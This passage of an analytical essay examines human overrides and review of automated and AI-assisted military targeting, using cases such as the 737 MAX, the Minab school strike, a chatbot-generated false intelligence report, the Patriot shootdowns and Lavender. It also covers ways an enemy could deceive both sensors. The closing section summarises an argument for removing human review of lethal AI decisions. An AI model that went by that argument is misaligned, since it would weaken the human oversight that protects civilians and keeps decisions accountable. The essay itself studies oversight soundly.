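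On the Lion Air flight before the fatal one, the captain used the cut-out and then restored power. The problem returned almost immediately, according to the NTSB, so the captain cut the power again and the crew flew on, trimming with a hand-operated wheel. A third person in the cockpit seems to have been crucial in finding this solution, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). After landing, the captain reported some of the warnings but not the nose-down movements or the use of the cut-out. The override had saved that flight, but the aircraft was still not fixed when the next crew took off.

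The second accident is a harder test of the cut-out because this crew used the switches. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Shortly after takeoff, one sensor put the angle between the nose and the airflow at 74.5 degrees, while the sensor on the other side put it at about 15. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian report, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

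MCAS first moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where lower numbers push the nose down. It then acted a second time, and the pilots trimmed back electrically, but only to 2.3 units, before they used the cut-out. Five seconds later the computer issued a third nose-down command, but the stabilizer did not move because the cut-out had worked as designed.

It had also left the stabilizer in a bad position and disabled the electric trim the pilots would normally have used to correct it. For the next two and a half minutes they pulled on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds. The aircraft climbed from about 1,500 feet above the airfield to 6,200, but its nose kept rising and falling. The first officer tried to trim manually and reported within seconds that it was not working. By then the aircraft was flying above its maximum operating speed with the engines still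 near takeoff thrust. The investigators judged that turning the trim wheel would have taken too much force and time, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary on an aviation-safety site.

The crew then appears to have switched the power back on. They made two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds after the second one, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. The recordings end 23 seconds after that movement began. All 157 people on board died.

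Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian report names the repeated MCAS commands and the false sensor reading behind them as the probable cause. According to SKYbrary, American investigators replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and listed inadequate use of electric trim and poor thrust management among the causes. The French BEA also criticized the crew's actions. After the Lion Air crash, US regulators had told pilots to leave the switches in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight. Boeing's checklist also suggested that pilots could first use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the tail, according to *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019).

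The American criticism may well be right, but the off switch could work only if the pilots recognized the fault, trimmed far enough, controlled their speed, cut the power and then left it off, all while a false stall warning shook the captain's control column. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the other alerts that a bad sensor would set off. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond did not adequately account for those alerts.

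The previous 737 model had a narrower override. One of its two cut-out switches could turn off the automatic trim alone and leave the pilots' electric trim working, whereas either switch on the MAX turned off both. The old switch would have given the crew of flight 302 a way to correct the stabilizer without reactivating MCAS. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates there was "no doubt" that the old arrangement would have saved the flight. That is too confident, since the crew had electric trim before the cut-out and did not use it enough.

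Boeing had also removed an override that pilots could use by instinct. Pulling back on the column of a 737 normally interrupts a nose-down trim command. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, because MCAS was meant to push the nose down when a pilot was pulling up too steeply. The change made sense as long as the sensor was right, but it left pilots without a natural defense against a false reading.

### The case for a plain off switch

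Boeing defended combining the switches by saying that pilots had always been supposed to flip both. A veteran 737 test pilot and an American Airlines captain told Baker and Gates that they couldn't think of a procedure that called for flipping only one. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former commercial pilot, argued that someone pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force is in no state to troubleshoot and needs "gut-level instinctive things to do". A gun crew with only seconds to act is in a similar position. If it has to choose among nine modes, it may choose wrongly or not at all.

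A plain switch is also easier to verify. It has only two positions, while nine modes that a crew can set independently have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Many of these would make no sense, but testers still have to establish that the system handles them properly. For example, if one operator orders a hold while another takes manual control, it must be clear whether the second operator can fire. Musandu tries to handle such conflicts by making the weapon wait for fresh target data whenever two of its rules apply at once, which causes a delay. Musandu also warns that tampering with the switch could cause the weapon to fire. Each additional mode gives an attacker another command to imitate.

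Even a simple switch takes some learning, though a crew can practice one action far more often than it can practice nine. According to the Indonesian findings reproduced by AirInsight, pilots moving to the MAX did not go over the runaway stabilizer procedure again, and relying on their memory of it was inappropriate.

### When to provide both

The choice turns mostly on the cost of stopping. Let *p* be the chance that the system is faulty, *H* the harm a faulty system would do if it kept running, and *C* the harm of being without it. If a shutdown would prevent all of *H*, it is worthwhile when

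*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*.

If losing a ship's gun for a few minutes would do half as much harm as letting a fault run, the crew should shut the gun down only when a fault is more likely than not. If refusing a single suspicious track would do only a fiftieth as much harm as firing on it wrongly, a chance of just over 2% that firing would be wrong is enough to justify refusing. Where an off switch is the only override and the harm from using it, *C*, is high, a sensible crew will let many real faults run.

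Designers should therefore provide finer overrides as well as an off switch whenever stopping the system could lead to deaths in any phase of its use. This applies to the munition, the ship's defense, the swarm, and any recommendation system that troops under attack rely on. An off switch alone is enough when *C* is close to zero in every phase, as it might be for software in a planning office with days to spare and analysts who can do the work without it.

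Every system should have an "off" control as well as any finer modes, because an operator who can't tell what is wrong won't know which finer mode to use. "Off" should be a single action that puts the system into the safe state for its current phase, and it should work without relying on the software it is meant to stop. The finer modes should be few enough for the crew to practice, and using one should not disable the controls needed to repair any damage.

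## Giving the operator evidence that can expose bad data

A veto helps only if the operator can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. If an outdated record still lists a clinic as a barracks, a target-recommendation system that uses it might show the operator a name, a map position, the category "barracks" and a confidence score of 94%. All four come from the system, so the operator cannot use them to check whether soldiers still use the building.

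Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, gives one reason. When a model draws on thousands of data points, a person can't check them all to find out whether the output is wrong. That is true, but a reviewer can reject a target without repeating the model's work. If the model has labeled a building a barracks, one recent photograph of ambulances outside it would be enough to refuse the target. The designer's job is to find the few facts that could overturn a recommendation and show them to the operator.

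### What a veto is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this evidence. Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong. Striking a wrong target does 100 units of harm, and refusing a valid target does 5. A reviewer catches 80% of the wrong recommendations but also refuses 5% of the valid ones.

Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong and the reviewer catches 16 of them. The reviewer also refuses 49 of the 980 valid ones. The average gain from the veto, per recommendation, is

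(0.02 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.98 × 0.05 × 5) = 1.6 − 0.245 = 1.355.

Now suppose bad data makes most of the wrong targets look right, so that the reviewer catches only 10% of them:

(0.02 × 0.1 × 100) − (0.98 × 0.05 × 5) = 0.2 − 0.245 = −0.045.

The veto now does slightly more harm than good, even though the reviewer is as diligent as before and the refusal button still works. With these figures, the reviewer has to catch at least 12.25% of the errors for the veto to avoid doing net harm.

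Telling the reviewer to refuse more often wouldn't solve the problem, because the reviewer would refuse more valid recommendations as well as more wrong ones. For refusals to do as much good as harm, the reviewer must be 2.45 times as likely to refuse a wrong recommendation as a valid one, and here the ratio is only 2.

The result also depends on how often the system is wrong. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Lavender, a system Israel used to identify Hamas targets in Gaza, made errors as much as 10% of the time. At that rate, and with the same invented penalties, the average penalty per recommendation would be 10 for approving everything and 4.5 for refusing everything, so a reviewer with no other evidence should refuse everything. The average penalties are equal when about 4.8% of recommendations are wrong.

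The harm from a wrong refusal depends on the system, and would be far above 5 for a ship under missile attack. With the values assumed here, though, the negative result is a poor argument for abolishing the veto. Abolishing it would reduce expected harm by 0.045 per recommendation, while evidence that raised the catch rate from 10% back to 80% would reduce it by 1.4.

An armed force may not notice that its veto has stopped working. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A headquarters that measures output will see the 49 valid targets its reviewer refused but may never hear about the 18 wrong ones the reviewer let through.

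### Evidence from outside the system

The most valuable addition is a second source that goes wrong for different reasons. If an image classifier has labeled a farm truck as a missile launcher, a second classifier trained on the same pictures will probably repeat the mistake, but a patrol that has driven past the truck probably won't. Designers can test a pair of sources by trying to name one event that would make both wrong. A target list and a digital map that draw on the same old database fail this test, because a single missed update would make both wrong. The target list and a satellite picture from last week would pass, because the picture doesn't depend on the database.

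Reviewers should count sources by where the information began. Ten reports that copy one database entry amount to one source, and a chatbot's rewording can make the copying hard to notice. Asking the same chatbot for a second opinion may make things worse. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' agreeable manner gives people false confidence and isolates them within their existing biases.

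A reviewer also needs to know the origin and age of each record. According to the foreword of a study of AI in intelligence work by CETaS (2024), a security research center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, source validation matters as much for AI as for traditional sources. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't ask where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of what is behind it.

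To judge whether a record is current, an operator needs to know when somebody last observed the fact it describes. The file's date isn't enough, because a clerk who corrects the spelling of a place name updates it without anyone having looked at the building. Records also become outdated at different rates. The position of a truck may be useless after ten minutes, while the use of a building can change within months and its walls may stand for decades. Designers can set an expiry period for each type of record and block the system from basing recommendations on expired ones. Digital signatures can reveal whether anyone has altered a record since its author signed it, but they can't show that the author was right.

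Stating uncertainty helps if it concerns what the operator has to decide. An image classifier may be 95% confident that a picture shows the building in the database, but that score doesn't cover whether soldiers are inside. If there is a 60% chance that soldiers still use the building, and the two uncertainties are independent, the chance that the target is a barracks is 0.95 × 0.6 = 57%. Operators who see only the 95% will approve strikes they would question if they saw the 57%. The scores should also be calibrated, so that about nine in ten targets scored at 90% turn out to be right. Testers can check this against past cases, but calibration may fail on unfamiliar data, and an adversarial input can produce a wrong label with a high score.

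Access to raw data gives operators a chance to catch altered inputs that a model can't, because these rarely fool a person who sees the original picture. But Khlaaf's objection applies here too, since giving a reviewer all the raw data is hardly better than giving them none. The display could instead show the two or three items whose removal would change the recommendation, with a link to the rest. Someone must also decide before the mission which original pictures the sensors should keep.

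Finally, the system should alert the operator when its sources disagree and state the disagreement itself, for example "database: barracks, 2015; satellite picture, last week: ambulances". The Air France 447 crew got messages about the consequences of a disagreement and had to guess at the cause. The system should also show a missing source with its own symbol. Otherwise, if the second camera is out of action, an operator who sees no alert may assume the sources agree.

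Most alerts will be false even when the second source is good. Suppose it flags 80% of the wrong targets and 5% of the valid ones in the earlier example. Of 1,000 recommendations, it flags 65, and only 16 of those are wrong. Operators who find that three in four alerts are false may start to ignore them. That would be a mistake, because under the invented harm values, striking a flagged target has an expected harm of 24.6, compared with 3.8 for refusing it. The sensible response to an alert is to hold that one target while somebody investigates and let the others go ahead.

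### Deceiving both sources

An enemy that knows about the second source will try to corrupt it too, and may not need to touch either sensor. A full-size decoy missile launcher with a metal frame and a heater inside can mislead an operator who checks a camera, a radar and a heat sensor, because all three correctly measure the same false object. The enemy can also attack a point that data from both sources passes through, such as the network that carries it or the software that merges it for display. Or it can corrupt one source and jam the other, relying on the operator to treat the missing data as agreement.

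Open sources are easier to target because anyone can publish. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to produce fake but convincing material that misleads Western analysts. Software that counts mentions might treat a few dozen invented articles and posts about a ship's cargo as broad agreement.

A second source therefore makes deception harder but not impossible. Deception is hardest when the two sources are of different types and the enemy can't predict which one the reviewer will consult. Old data can also help, because an enemy can't go back and stage a month of activity. A launcher that appears overnight in a field where last month's pictures show no tracks, guards or supply trucks deserves suspicion. That check won't expose a decoy that the enemy set up long in advance, and it would wrongly cast doubt on a real launcher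 that had just arrived.

### The school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. No enemy deception is known to have played a part. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). But within a week of the strike, the military's first two reviews indicated that US forces had hit the school, according to sources cited in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

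Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. CNN's sources said it was at least partly to blame and that the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, cited in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), argues that the school had stopped being part of a Guard Corps compound by 2016. If so, the information was at least nine years out of date.

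The military may have had better information all along. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the investigation found people had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and that computer systems did not exchange data. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) makes a more serious allegation, which it attributes to CNN, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

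If these reports are right, the military had two of the remedies in some form and still struck the school. The database flagged old records, but commanders could proceed anyway. An analyst had recorded the building's true use, but the note didn't reach whoever approved the target. This is an argument for blocking any recommendation that relies on an expired record until a named person has confirmed the record from a newer source. But under such a rule, a force that opens a war with a database full of old entries would have to give up or postpone many valid targets.

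Maven's part in the strike is disputed. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, analyzes data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. It supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believes a human made the final decision.

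There was also speculation about Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used on the first day of the war. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that it mainly sifted through intelligence reports and that people still drove the targeting process. Baker puts much more of the blame on Maven and the officials behind it, writing that some people "failed to update a database" and that others built a system fast enough to make that failure deadly.

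*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. The newsletter's headline goes too far, since the review reportedly lists overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. Bloomberg and Petraeus may both be right, because software can recommend a target that a person then approves. What that person could see matters more to anyone designing an override. Approvers had a real chance of stopping the strike if they saw the date of the record, but little chance if they saw only a category and a score.

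The reported death tolls conflict. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and Small Wars Journal gives 175. Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children is compatible with the UN's total. In every account, most of the dead were children. The UN mission also cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Palantir has since upgraded the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, Keating writes, citing Bloomberg. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. How much this helps depends on which sources are checked. Rereading the same database will still show a barracks, but comparing each entry with recent pictures and searching analysts'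 notes on other systems might have revealed the school.

The military also has to study its errors to know how many wrong targets its reviewers let through. After a noteworthy strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency would almost always carry out a third, deeper review of all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources said it had not begun one in this case by early July. They also said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes. But a US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third review, and that the failures went back years and needed more study.

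### The Chinese ship

The evidence about the Chinese ship is weaker because it all comes from one news report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, 2026, relies on four anonymous sources. That spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

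*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Commanders received a document that looked like any other intelligence report and prepared to intercept the ship.

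Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper into the report" and found that AI had generated it, according to the CNN article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). It is unclear why they looked. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with the discovery, but this seems to be a misreading, since CNN describes the analyst as the report's author.

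No official has confirmed this in the published accounts. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's judgment.

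It is also unclear whether the chatbot had bad data or made a bad inference from good data. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning the model made something up. That is plausible, but a garbled manifest or a false article online could have led to the same sentence. Commanders reading the finished report had no way to tell which had happened.

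The report misled commanders in large part because it used the standard format, which readers trust because an analyst's judgment normally lies behind it. If the report had marked the nuclear claim as a chatbot's inference that no analyst had checked, commanders would have known to ask for the manifest before they sent up aircraft. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

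### Why Petrov doubted the warning

Stanislav Petrov had several pieces of evidence to compare when the Soviet satellite system reported an American attack in 1983. The system showed five missiles, and Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not picked up any missiles. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket flames. Sunlight on clouds doesn't produce a radar echo, so radar was a good check on this particular error.

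In the first minutes, an empty radar screen was weak evidence that no missiles had been launched, because ground radar can detect a missile only once it has risen above the horizon. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at about even. He correctly judged the alarm to be false, but another careful officer with the same evidence might have reported an attack.

Petrov began to doubt the warning because it didn't look like the war he expected, but the false reports of 2026 looked ordinary. During a war with Iran, a ship carrying nuclear components was the kind of thing American commanders were watching for, and a Guard Corps base was a normal target. Experience helps people notice what is strange, but it helps little against an error that fits their expectations. To catch that kind of error, they need evidence from a separate source, such as a photograph or a manifest.

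The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the nuclear warning and command system may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. This could happen, for example, if software merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment. An officer who saw only "attack, 90%" could not tell that one source reported missiles and the other did not. Separate displays would also make the officer harder to deceive. An enemy who had heard about Petrov's reasoning could simulate hundreds of missiles instead of five, but would also have to fake the matching radar echoes.

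## Giving the operator time and reason to disagree

An officer with separate satellite and radar displays can compare them only if there is time to look at both. The officer must also be willing to believe the machine is wrong, which is hard if it has been right all week.

### The time budget

An override is usable only if the person can finish using it before the harm becomes irreversible:

time until irreversible harm − delays in sensing and transmission > time to notice + understand + decide + act

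Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 kilometers away, flying straight at the ship at 300 meters per second. The missile will arrive in 24,000 / 300 = 80 seconds. The radar and computer take 10 seconds to form a track and display it, and the crew must give the order to fire at least 15 seconds before impact for the ship's defenses to reach the missile in time. That leaves the crew 55 seconds. If they need 5 seconds to notice the track, 25 to work out what it is, 10 to decide and 5 to act, they have 10 seconds to spare.

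The crew's spare time disappears quickly when a missile arrives sooner, because the fixed delays stay the same. If the missile flies so low that the radar first detects it at 12 kilometers, it will arrive in 40 seconds and the crew will have only 15 for its own work. A missile flying at 900 meters per second arrives from 24 kilometers in under 27 seconds and leaves the crew less than 2. Designers should also allow for slow responses. A crew that takes 45 seconds on average will sometimes take 60, and may do so when the track is ambiguous.

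The deadline is different if the approaching object is an airliner and the crew needs to stop its own weapon. With a gun, the crew must act before the shells leave the barrel, but a missile that can be aborted in flight gives the crew more time and lets it reverse a decision to fire.

Sometimes no crew can realistically decide in time. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defense system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part directly. In such cases, people can exercise judgment only beforehand, when they decide whether to switch on the automatic mode and what it may shoot at.

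### How many cases one person can review

Reviewers at a headquarters have more time for each decision but also have a queue. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and ten reviewers are always on duty. Each recommendation can get

10 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes.

One person spending 20 seconds on each could approve all 1,000 in just over five and a half hours. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real unit.

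The figure of 14.4 minutes is a high estimate because it assumes that recommendations arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If 500 of them arrive in the two hours before a planned attack, each gets 2.4 minutes. Keeping ten seats filled around the clock takes at least 30 people working eight-hour shifts. If reviewers can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse, they will be more likely to approve when the queue is long.

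### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what the machine does not flag. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. An operator can make either error even with plenty of time to decide.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat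 more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore be riskier than none, though changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, which dates from 2022. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be.

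The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion by far the bigger problem. That figure looks too high. The 516 trials counted for the cadets are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the count probably includes many trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

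Other experiments found much more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed civilian participants a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, disagreed with them at random in half of the trials. When it did, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67% of the time. Their accuracy in those trials fell by 18 and 24 percentage points, respectively.

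The difference in available evidence probably explains much of the gap between these results. Participants in the aircraft task could look at the wings again, while those in the drone task had to rely on a fading memory. The drone participants felt only about 55% confident in their first answers, so deferring to a partner that seemed competent was not foolish. Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task did not resemble real military target identification.

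A British study with a co-author from the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory found a milder effect. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or synthetic and gave them guidance that was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with 76% of the correct guidance and 43% of the incorrect guidance. People without guidance get about 33% of such faces wrong, so the incorrect guidance seems to have added about 10 percentage points of error. Guidance had the same effect whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

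*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) also found people and machines about equally persuasive. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Thirty changed their choice when the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed it again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. A review system could therefore always show the best argument against a strike next to the recommendation.

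Fatigue can make reviewers worse at judging their own accuracy. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 active-duty personnel search sonar images for threats on the seabed while staying awake for more than 24 hours. Software highlighted possible targets, but it did not help them find more when they were rested (79.4% with it, 78.7% without), and they accepted between 21% and 27% of its wrong cues. Their accuracy held up through the night, perhaps partly because of practice, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Because the navy uses confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate, a tired reviewer's rating deserves less weight than a rested one's.

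Expertise helps, but it is unclear how much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their real work. But a study of 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a large effect even among specialists. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A targeting system that performs well for its first month might have a similar effect on its reviewers.

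Telling people that the machine can be wrong is a weak remedy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an image-classification experiment in which unassisted participants misjudged 4% of the images on which the AI gave bad advice. Participants with the AI misjudged 35% of them, and those who also received a warning misjudged 32%. The warning made more difference in a second phase, when the rates were 24% without it and 15% with it.

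Asking reviewers to judge the case before they see the AI's answer is more promising. A randomized experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, supports this approach. But participants in the drone task also answered first, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Reviewers will probably keep their first judgment more often if they can go back to the evidence behind it.

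### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. In either mode the operator can abort a missile in flight. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army fielded the Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode, but crews began to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, to no effect.

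During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defense. The crew's screen showed icons representing the computer's conclusions, according to MIT Technology Review. The system could also send a coded signal asking an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that this equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. The crew could have stopped the engagement, but it had little independent evidence for doing so, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

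After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before firing. The system could remain in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared the supposed target, it turned on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

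Breaking Defense gives a slightly different version, in which the Army took the batteries off automatic mode and a misunderstood order turned it back on. In Hawley's more detailed account, automatic mode had stayed on during the hold, so lifting the hold amounted to an order to fire. Whenever somebody lifts a hold, a safer design would return to a mode that requires approval for each shot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight, because the crew had done what the Army trained it to do and probably never knew the missile was heading for an F/A-18.

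The numbers help explain why the crews trusted the system. In 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements amounted to about 1 in 20,000 flights, which sounds excellent, but they were also 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, because there were so few real missiles to shoot at. When the system recommends firing, the operator needs the second rate, because it counts only the cases in which the Patriots engaged a target.

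The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, first responded by barring them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Since there is often no time to get authorization to fire at a ballistic missile, Hawley says this in effect removed the Patriot from combat. No more missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification equipment, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing more information between air-defense systems and giving operators more control. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. But according to Hawley, as of 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

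### The Vincennes

People can also overrule a machine that is right. On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted its own mistaken judgment instead. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

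More human control would not have saved Flight 655, since people decided to fire. A rule that the ship may fire only if the crew and the computer both classify the target as hostile might have saved it. The same rule would also have spared the Tornado if the crew had formed its own view from other evidence. The drawback is that the ship will hold its fire against a real attacker whenever either the crew or the computer wrongly classifies it as not hostile. This drawback is smaller when there are many airliners and few attackers nearby, as is usual outside a major war.

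### What is alleged about Lavender

*+972 Magazine*, the source of the error rate for Israel's Lavender system, also reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, as Keating recounts. In an essay on AI in war, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, quote a user who described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, officers used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic of the target.

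The Israeli army rejects this account. It has said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They rely on later reporting by the *Washington Post* and think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept.

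These accounts are partly compatible. The officer was describing 20 seconds "at this stage", so someone else may have checked the target later. An army can also require an independent examination that its officers skip when the queue is long. And if commanders decided to accept a high rate of error, a more careful reviewer applying their standard would still have approved many wrong targets. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from testimony alone. Records of how long each review took, what the reviewer opened and how often reviewers refused would do much to settle it, and any force that relies on human review should keep them.

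### The case for removing human review

Hill and Gerras take the Lavender testimony as evidence that human review will fail in a fast, intense war. They argue that sensors and autonomous weapons require decisions faster than people can make them, creating a bottleneck in which each delay makes the next decision more out of date. Reviewers may then bundle many recommendations into one approval, defer to the AI, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them. Each of these keeps a person formally in the loop while the machine decides. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They add that a machine designed to weigh the risks to people might choose more compassionately than a hurried officer.

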